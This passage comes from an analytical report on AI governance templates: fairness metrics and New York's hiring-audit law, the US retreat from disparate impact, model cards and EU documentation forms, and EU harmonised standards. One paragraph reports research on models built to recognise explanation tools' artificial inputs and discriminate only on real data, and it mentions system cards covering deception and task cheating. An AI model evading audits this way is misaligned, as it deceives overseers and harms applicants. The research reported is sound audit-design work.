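Two other measures deal with accuracy. Equalised error rates require capable applicants to have the same chance of selection in every group, and incapable applicants to have the same chance of being selected by mistake. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that if 80% of the men with a given score can do the job, 80% of the women with that score can too. The equivalent for a yes-or-no decision requires the same share of each group's selected applicants to be able to do the job.

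In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a screener generally can't meet both requirements. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of a group that can do the job, $t$ the share of those capable people whom the screener selects, and $v$ the share of selected applicants who are capable. Then the share of incapable applicants who get through is

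$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

If $t$ and $v$ are the same in two groups but $p$ differs, $f$ must also differ, unless the screener selects no incapable people or no capable people.

Take two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 60 can do the job, and in group B, 30 can. The screener selects 60 people from group A, of whom 48 are capable. It could treat group B in several ways:

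| What the screener equalises | Selected from B | Capable among them | Incapable who get through, A and B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected applicants who are capable | 30 | 24 | 30% and 9% | 0.50 |
| Error rates | 45 | 24 | 30% and 30% | 0.75 |
| Selection rates | 60 | At most 30 | 30% and at least 43% | 1.00 |

Even a perfect screener, which selected all the capable people and nobody else, would have a ratio of 0.50. This is a decisive objection to the four-fifths rule only if the employer's records of who is capable are right. If supervisors underrated people from group B, or earlier employers denied them training, the figure of 30 may reflect discrimination. The best argument for the impact ratio is that it doesn't rely on those records. Calculating error rates also requires knowing how the rejected people would have performed, which employers rarely do.

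An auditor can report several measures even though the proofs rule out satisfying all of them. New York's rule sets no pass mark, so the city could keep the ratio and also require error rates where employers have the data.

Searching for a less discriminatory alternative avoids having to choose one perfect measure. An employer would compare several screeners that predict job performance about equally well and use the one with the smallest disparity. According to Watkins and colleagues, a US bank that finds such an alternative to its lending model has to adopt it and should then assess the new model from the beginning. Hiring law is less demanding, because the applicant who sues has to identify the alternative. The search also brings back the question of whether a screener works, because employers have to measure how useful screeners are before they can call two of them equally useful. This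 makes the search the strongest candidate for a better method than New York's audit, but also far more expensive.

### How an enforcement guide became a software setting

In 2015, Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a general formula for computer scientists and named it "disparate impact". According to Watkins and colleagues, the formula lost parts of the original rule. The 1978 rule described what certain agencies would generally regard as evidence of disparate impact, whereas the formula defined it. The formula also replaced hiring with any favourable outcome, and race, sex and ethnic groups with any division of people into two groups. It compared the minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group.

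That last change can reverse a result. Suppose most applicants are men, and an employer selects 40% of the men and 60% of the women. Under the Guidelines, the men's ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The formula instead divides the women's rate by the men's, giving 1.5, which passes.

Watkins and colleagues then examined seven fairness toolkits, software packages that measure bias, and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, and labelled any result within it a "pass". IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Two commercial products offered the threshold to lenders, who work under different discrimination laws.

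Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, since it called the measure a "selection rate ratio" and suggested no threshold. It had about 392,000 of the roughly 676,000 downloads recorded for the four toolkits with figures, so a toolkit could succeed without the rule. But some users want a number for deciding when to stop. Watkins and colleagues describe a data scientist who couldn't find a threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AI Fairness 360 and used 80%.

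Several toolkits also offer a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio passes. An employer that uses one to comply with discrimination law could end up breaking it, because Title VII has prohibited employers since 1991 from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

Watkins and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. They acknowledge that regulators with few resources use it outside court, and an employer would want to know what might prompt an investigation. Their main point still holds. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and a high ratio doesn't guarantee winning a case.

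The 80% threshold spread because it was available, simple and apparently official. This was not lock-in in the strict sense, because no law required a toolkit for medical or lending models to suggest 80%, and a user could change the threshold without waiting for anyone else.

### Governments' tools

Governments also spread some of these methods. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed AI governance tools that governments and international bodies had published or promoted. It covered 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic: the four-fifths rule outside its original setting, and the explanation techniques SHAP and LIME.

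LIME explains one decision made by a complex model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the model responds to each, and fits a simple formula to those responses. For a rejected résumé, the formula might give the most weight to a gap in employment.

SHAP divides the credit for a result among the inputs. Suppose a model gives an applicant 0 points with neither a degree nor experience, 6 with only the degree, 2 with only the experience and 10 with both. The degree adds 6 points if it is added before experience and 8 if it is added after, so SHAP credits the degree with the average, 7, and experience with the other 3.

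Such figures can help an engineer find a mistake, but they don't establish that a degree matters for the job or that the model treats groups fairly. They can also mislead, because many of the altered inputs don't resemble real people. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models that recognised the artificial inputs and discriminated by race only on real data, while the explanations pointed to harmless features. A vendor under pressure to pass an explanation test could build a model that does the same.

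Kaye and Dixon's percentage includes tools that merely mention a measure. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* notes that a 2021 paper from NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, referred only briefly to SHAP and LIME. The review is evidence that questionable methods reached official guidance, but not that a third of governments' tools gave wrong answers.

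The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had a related problem with its online catalogue of AI tools. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 entries that used or referred to the three measures, and IAPP put the number at 15. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the concerns but said that the organisation could not vet every tool. A company may reasonably assume that someone has vetted the methods in an official catalogue.

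### Local Law 144 in practice

In New York, the first difficulty was finding audits to judge. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published in the law's first six months, and the student investigators for *Null Compliance* found about as many.

The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found potential violations that the city had missed. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. All the companies in the review had published bias audits, so the findings don't cover employers who published none.

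The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had never examined why it received so few complaints. One of the Comptroller's test callers was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department has since agreed to get more help from the city's technology office, improve its reviews, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

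These changes could produce more and better audits without changing what the audits measure. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a broader study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The findings could give the council grounds to revise the template, but the study itself does not change the ratio.

### The federal retreat

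While New York promised tougher enforcement, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the legal theory behind the ratio. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC stopped its disparate-impact investigations, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* recounts. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that could contain biases. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

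On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid such results. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than other candidates.

The example of two groups of 100 applicants shows why this argument has some merit. An employer using the screener that selects 30 people from group B would need 18 more from that group to reach a ratio of 0.8. If no better screener exists, the employer can select them only by treating group B differently. But the 1978 procedure also let employers justify a lower ratio by proving that the test worked. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected that part too. It called the validation duties onerous and argued that employers' tests are presumptively related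 to the job.

The opinion also cites a law professor's article for a version of the displacement claim, that burdensome validation studies discourage employers from trying innovative hiring practices. The cost of validation makes this plausible, but it could also discourage employers from using tests that don't work.

Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM kept its own requirement that hiring methods be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

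Private employers, however, still have reasons to calculate the ratio. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so neither the president nor the EEOC can remove it. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the Guidelines, but Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes the agenda as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. By October 2026, the EEOC had submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

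The government even renewed part of the system during the retreat. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements unchanged until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the request dated from the Biden administration and had drawn no responses in its 60-day public comment period. Such renewals are routine, so a record-keeping requirement can remain in force after the policy changes.

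### Whether vendors kept the ratio

If hiring-tool vendors kept including the ratio in their products after the law behind it was no longer in force, that would be good evidence that tooling can sustain a template on its own. The evidence so far is more about compliance advisers and software designers than vendors. Berkshire Associates' *EEOC's UGESP Recordkeeping Requirements Extended Through 2029* advises employers to continue keeping data on applicants' race and sex, from which anyone can calculate the ratio. *Pramana* (May 2026), which proposes a way to record the evidence behind automated decisions, presents its records as ready to use in New York's audit.

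Existing law can explain both examples, because the record-keeping rules and New York's law are still in force. The federal retreat has removed only one of the reasons to use the ratio, so researchers can't yet use it to separate the influence of tooling from that of law.

An EEOC withdrawal of the Guidelines would provide a better test of path dependence. Vendors with no customers in New York would then have less reason to offer the ratio, though private lawsuits would still give them some. If they kept it as the default while customers asked for validation or error rates, existing tooling would be a likely cause. But they might also drop it quickly, because an employer who calculates a low ratio creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use, and one who changes a hiring test because of the ratio now risks being accused of racial discrimination.

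## Model cards and other documentation formats

A documentation form leaves developers more freedom than the impact ratio does, because it specifies the headings but not the answers. The best-known forms for AI began as voluntary proposals by researchers in 2018. By July 2025, the EU had written three sets of its own, so we can trace which of the original ideas survived.

### Datasheets and model cards

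Electronics makers publish a datasheet for every component, listing its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets used to train and test AI. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it should be used for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

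Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They said the questions were not a checklist and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. They opposed automating the process because that would remove the need to think, and they warned that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany each trained model. Its nine sections cover the model's identity, its intended use, relevant factors, how the developer measured performance, the test data, the training data, a quantitative analysis, ethical issues, and any remaining warnings. Factors are whatever might change how well the model works, such as a person's skin type or the camera. The most important section was the quantitative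 analysis, which would report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. If every developer did this, buyers could compare models on fairness as well as overall accuracy.

The proposal acknowledged that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and it did not call for companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

### From repositories to European law

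Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face built the model card into each model's page as a text file with a machine-readable header. Its standard template includes sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

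Large AI companies expanded the format into system cards, which also cover the safeguards and other software around a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed leading developers' documents and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covered biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and attacks by outside testers. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own and the model's attempts to cheat on tasks. Neither company limited its system card to what would fit in a two-page format.

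Other researchers redesigned the model card for regulators. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the fields of model and data cards to the EU's AI law while it was still a draft.

The final AI Act led to three templates. The first, Annex IV, lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems and uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data. The second, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, belongs to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The Decoder reports that it covers architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use. The form marks which items a developer must give to firms that build on its model and which it must give to authorities if they ask. The third is a six-page document in which developers of general-purpose models summarise their training data for the public.

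| Subject | 2018 proposals | Annex IV | Model Documentation Form | Public data summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results for separate groups | Yes | For the people the system is meant for | No | No |
| Origin of training data | Yes in datasheets, if possible in model cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used to train the model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Respect for copyright opt-outs | No | No | No | Yes |
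| Who can read it | Anyone | Authorities and certifiers | Authorities and firms using the model | Anyone |

The Model Documentation Form leaves out the part of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, test results broken down by group. The AI Act doesn't require test results in the documentation of ordinary general-purpose models, and the code of practice deals with the most capable ones in its chapter on safety and security. There is a reasonable case for the change. A developer can count a smile detector's errors for older women and younger men because the software has only one task, but a chatbot has thousands, and its developer often can't know who will use it for what.

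The readership also changed. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to help people affected by a model seek a remedy, but those people have no right to see the Model Documentation Form.

### What developers write

In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that the models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. But developers filled in the sections very unevenly:

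| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Evaluation sections that gave results usually reported one figure for the whole test set, so separate results for different groups were already rare long before the EU wrote its form.

The environmental sections show how much tools can affect documentation. Of the 639 sections, 542 appeared to come from two model-building programs, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, which wrote the text automatically. Their users disclosed something that almost nobody else did, probably without deciding to. Gebru and colleagues opposed this kind of automation, but it produced information that would otherwise have been missing. Software can record an emissions figure more easily than it can identify a model's likely misuses, and if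 it filled in the misuse section, it might produce only a plausible paragraph. Researchers are nevertheless working on programs that write model and data cards, and *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for them.

Lack of time doesn't explain the empty sections well. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. Downloads rose 29% in one batch of models and showed no clear change in the other, so the commercial reward for a better card is uncertain. Testing a model on different groups of people takes longer than 40 minutes, and developers who have never run such tests have no results to report.

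By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models had a model card. Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields in 75.2% of cases, but many contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content. The number of governance terms in a model's documentation had almost nothing to do with the model's popularity and depended much more on the developer's habits.

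Model cards don't have much of a common format. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about usage. This is poor evidence of lock-in, since a developer loses little by changing headings that hardly anyone else uses.

Leading companies have also become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 items of information, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that part of the fall comes from new companies in the sample and stricter criteria. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

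The index had more success in 2024, when it asked companies to submit standard reports. The companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. A common format seems to work better when someone reads the answers and publishes a ranking.

Signing the EU's code has made little visible difference to transparency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gave models from signatories an average transparency score of 27.6, against 26.3 for models from non-signatories. Signatories' models scored lower on computing and energy, probably because more of the other models were open-weight. Signatories don't have to publish the code's documentation form, so a low score for public transparency doesn't mean they broke the code.

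### The EU's training-data summaries

The public summary became compulsory for new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rule until August 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI and Google put brief descriptions of their training data in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that they had largely done the same for earlier models. They may have kept the familiar format out of habit, but they also faced no fines at the time.

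Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four such summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got 93% for transparency and Phi-4 got 33%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

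The number of summaries found rose quickly after enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab counted 39 on 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80 and believed that another 46 were missing (*GPAI Training Transparency*). Some of the increase may come from better searching, since many companies put their summaries on obscure pages.

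The summaries did not improve as more were published. Of the 64 graded so far, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency. OpenAI's six all got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, the group found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated version they had used. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether they did.

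The grades are harsher than a legal test would be, because the group treats optional questions as compulsory, but they are still useful for comparing developers who used the same template. Midjourney got a D and a D+. Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ on both measures, so the template evidently doesn't prevent good answers. Companies with valuable data sources, or lawsuits over them, have more to lose by answering well.

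Companies can also take a law's wording as a guide to the least they must disclose. California requires a "high-level summary" of training data, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings kept closely to that phrase, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

### Impact assessments

Organisations write impact assessments to identify the risks of a system before they use it. US federal agencies have had to do this for privacy since a 2002 law. In 2008, Bamberger and Mulligan compared how the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department handled plans to put radio chips in travel documents. Homeland Security, which had an influential privacy office, examined the risks in far more depth. Both agencies had the same legal duty, so expertise and independence within the agency seem to have mattered more than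 the form.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments complete before automating decisions about people, turns their answers into a risk score. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions has its risk score reduced by 15%. A lower score can mean lighter requirements, so a department near a threshold has a reason to claim one more precaution whether or not it would help. The privacy professionals Waldman studied had a similar motive when they wanted records mainly to protect against later accusations.

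### Agents and frequent updates

A model card describes one model at one time. Suppose two companies build assistants on the same model, one that can read a customer's calendar and one that can also send payments. The model card would be the same for both, though a mistake by the second assistant could empty a bank account. The risk depends on the tools, permissions and instructions that each company adds. Annex IV of the EU AI Act would cover these additions in a high-risk system, but many assistants fall outside that category.

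Updates make the problem worse. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely revise a card after changing a model's abilities or safeguards. The EU summaries have a related problem with model families. Google used one document for models that differed considerably, while OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not have needed a second summary if Sol is only a modified version of Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

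Developers also train models on text written by other models. Chae and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can inherit the other model's behaviors, including what it refuses to do, without its card mentioning the source. They propose a safety card with fields for these influences. The Commission's template already has a section on synthetic data, so the newer format improves on the model card in this area.

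### Alternatives to the forms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. For the assistant that sends payments, the main claim might be that it won't send money to a stranger. Three smaller claims could support it: the assistant can pay only accounts that the customer has approved, separate software enforces this limit, and testers failed to get around it. If the company later lets the assistant approve new accounts, the first of these claims fails, and readers can see that the main claim needs new support. A model card could include the same test results without an explanation of how they support the main claim.

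Safety cases, too, can be treated as a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. Safety cases are also harder to compare with one another than forms are, and it takes an expert to find the weak step in the argument.

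Mamirov and colleagues want developers to publish core facts in a standard machine-readable format, so that a program can check thousands of models at once. They used language models to grade the existing documentation of 50 models for less than $3. But such programs check whether information is present, not whether it is true. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) says that a model card describes the limitations of a whole system and can't represent how that system reasons about a particular concept.

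Continuous logs record what a system does after release, so they are better suited to agents. The AI Act already requires them for high-risk systems. A log could show that an assistant tried to pay the wrong person, but nobody can consult it before the assistant goes on sale, and it may contain customers' private data.

A developer of general-purpose models doesn't have to organise its technical documentation according to the EU's form. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers may sign the code or comply another way. The documentation could include a safety case, but it would still need the facts the Act requires, such as energy use. Providers of high-risk systems can similarly choose the layout of their documentation but not its required content. For the public summary, the Act makes the Commission's template compulsory.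 In all three cases a developer can also publish a safety case, so the forms don't prohibit this better method, but completing them takes some of the time and money that could go towards it.

### What a common format is worth

The EU summaries are the best evidence for a common format. Because companies answered the same questions, researchers could see within days of enforcement that every company had left out the websites it crawled. This would have been hard to see with 947 different section names. Blankvoort and colleagues would standardise the template further, because its open-ended questions drew such varied answers that comparing them took a lot of work.

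More standardisation would suit some subjects better than others. Facts such as a dataset's version or a crawler's name fit well in fixed fields, but explanations of how an agent might fail do not. A long list of fields could also encourage developers to write less about dangers that the fields don't cover. So far, the long system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies with their own reasons to discuss such dangers will add sections for them.

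Changing the template would also be fairly easy. The Commission controls it, the explanatory notice allows for a review in light of experience, and developers would have little software to replace. A compulsory field for the version of Common Crawl used would take minutes to fill in. But publishers would then know which copy of the web to search for their own articles, and companies facing copyright claims have good reason to oppose that.

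## The European standards for high-risk AI

The Commission can change its training-data form on its own, but for high-risk systems it depends on private standards bodies to turn the AI Act's requirements into instructions engineers can follow. Firms don't have to use these harmonised standards, but those that do gain a legal advantage that no model card offers. By October 2026 only one standard carried that advantage, and the duties it supports don't apply until December 2027. There is therefore almost no evidence about how firms will use the standards, although there is good evidence about how they were written.

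### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985, the EU has kept most technical detail out of its product laws. Lawmakers set "essential requirements", for example that a high-risk AI system must be robust, and standards describe how to meet them. The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

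1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the EU's three recognised standards bodies. For AI it chose two, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Its experts come from the national bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
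4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the original request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so following the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. Before citation, the standard has no legal effect. A European Commission checklist limits the presumption to requirements the standard covers, so a firm following a standard that covers half of an article gets the presumption for only that half. The European Parliament or a member state can later object to a standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

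### Why firms will probably follow a voluntary standard

A company that follows a cited standard for its résumé screener has to show that it did what the standard requires. An authority can still challenge the product but has to explain what is wrong with it. A company that uses its own method instead has to show that the method satisfies the Act. Annex IV requires the company to describe in detail the solutions it used in place of the standards, and its quality management system must cover them too. Officials then have to judge a method they may never have seen.

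For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has applied harmonised standards. Article 43 of the Act makes an exception for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers can do their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write if the standards are late or inadequate. Otherwise they must pay a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, to assess the system.

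The AI Act allows a firm to replace the bias test in a standard with a better one. Suppose the standard test costs a firm €50,000, and the better test costs €40,000 plus €30,000 to convince the authorities that it meets the Act. The firm will choose the standard test. If 20 firms could share the cost of convincing the authorities, each would pay €41,500 for the better test and save €8,500. Staying with the standard test would then be lock-in in the strict sense. In practice, competitors may not want to share, and evidence about one product may not convince an official about another.

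### The missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

The draft standards had problems that more time alone would not have fixed. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

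In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

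MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several of the standards projects objected to handpicked drafting groups and asked for the consensus process back. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

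The postponed comments create the more serious risk of path dependence. If a national body finds a fault but still supports the draft, firms will buy software and train staff for the faulty version. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, but by then a correction will cost those firms money. The first standard, at least, did not take the shortcut, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from a seller of standards, records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

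Lawmakers then postponed the deadlines for firms. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Systems for sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

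The missing standards were one of the stated reasons for the postponement. The Act allowed firms to comply without them, and the Commission could have written common specifications instead. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Lawmakers thus treated these voluntary standards as nearly indispensable to firms. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, whose developers can use a code of practice that carries no presumption of conformity.

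### What the first standard covers

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The citation came almost three and a half years after the original request.

The standard covers Article 17, which requires a provider to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for planning, checking and correcting its work. The standards expert adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard had to cover the whole article. The article includes design control, testing, data handling, monitoring after sale, incident reports, record-keeping and the responsibilities of staff.

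Several of those subjects also have their own articles, and EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with the technical requirements in those articles. A company that followed the standard perfectly would still need another way to show that its résumé screener was accurate enough under Article 15. adamleonsmith notes that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers, which surprises people who haven't worked with regulatory quality systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", a strong claim for a standard that covers one article of the Act.

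The other standards were still in development in October 2026:

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to enquiry in May; German comments closed on 11 November |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to enquiry in May |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft published in Slovenia in July |
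| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Part of the prEN 18229 series | In development |

The draft numbers come from lists by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site that has changed its numbering of the 18229 series. EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long after the German comment period, the Commission will cite it in August 2027, about four months before the first duties apply. Citation could come sooner if the formal vote is skipped, or much later if the enquiry result is poor.

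### Why quality management came first

One possible reason is that experts can agree on how a company should organise its work before they agree on what it should measure. Agreeing on how to measure bias is hard, for example, because the main fairness measures conflict and a single standard has to cover hiring, education and border control. A quality management standard can require a company to have a testing procedure without specifying the test.

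The risk management draft leaves a similar choice open. According to DIN, the German standards body, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses almost the same wording. The committee seems to have taken part of its template from medical devices, an older industry in which manufacturers also decide how much risk is acceptable for each product.

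The Commission could still object to such freedom. Under its checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is mostly about the company, but this can be justified because Article 17 is too. That justification won't apply to the drafts on accuracy and bias.

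The dates only partly support the idea that process comes first. DIN dates the start of the risk management project to April 2024, six months before the committee's members approved the quality management project. Risk management is also largely about process, yet its standard is still a draft. Logging is more technical, but its draft went to enquiry in the same month as the risk management draft. An international draft on logging had also reached consensus by October 2025, shortly before the enquiry on EN 18286 began.

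What a system should record is fairly uncontroversial, and EN 18286 could build on ISO 9001, a long-established standard for quality management in any industry. How quickly a standard is finished seems to depend more on how much people already agree about its content than on whether it covers process or technology. This conclusion is tentative because there are so few standards, and the Commission's complaints about structure and scope suggest that poor coordination also caused delays.

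The order of the standards favours companies that already have compliance departments and the vendors who sell them checklists and record-keeping software. They can start building for EN 18286 now, while a firm that specialises in bias tests has no cited standard to build for. If the bias standard isn't ready by December 2027, providers will still have to examine their data for bias. Many would probably use whatever measure their software already offers, such as the impact ratio, and auditors could get used to that measure before the committee has chosen one.

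However, starting with quality management could make later changes easier. A company with a good system for choosing and reviewing its tests can replace one bias measure with another without reorganising the rest of its work. That would be an advantage over New York's rule, whose template consists almost entirely of the bias calculation.

### The international standard that didn't fit

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, was an obvious rival to EN 18286. Certifiers and software vendors had about two and a half years to build a business on it before the European standard existed. If an established market could determine which standard a regulator accepts, the Commission should have accepted ISO/IEC 42001.

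The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is about the risks that a product poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

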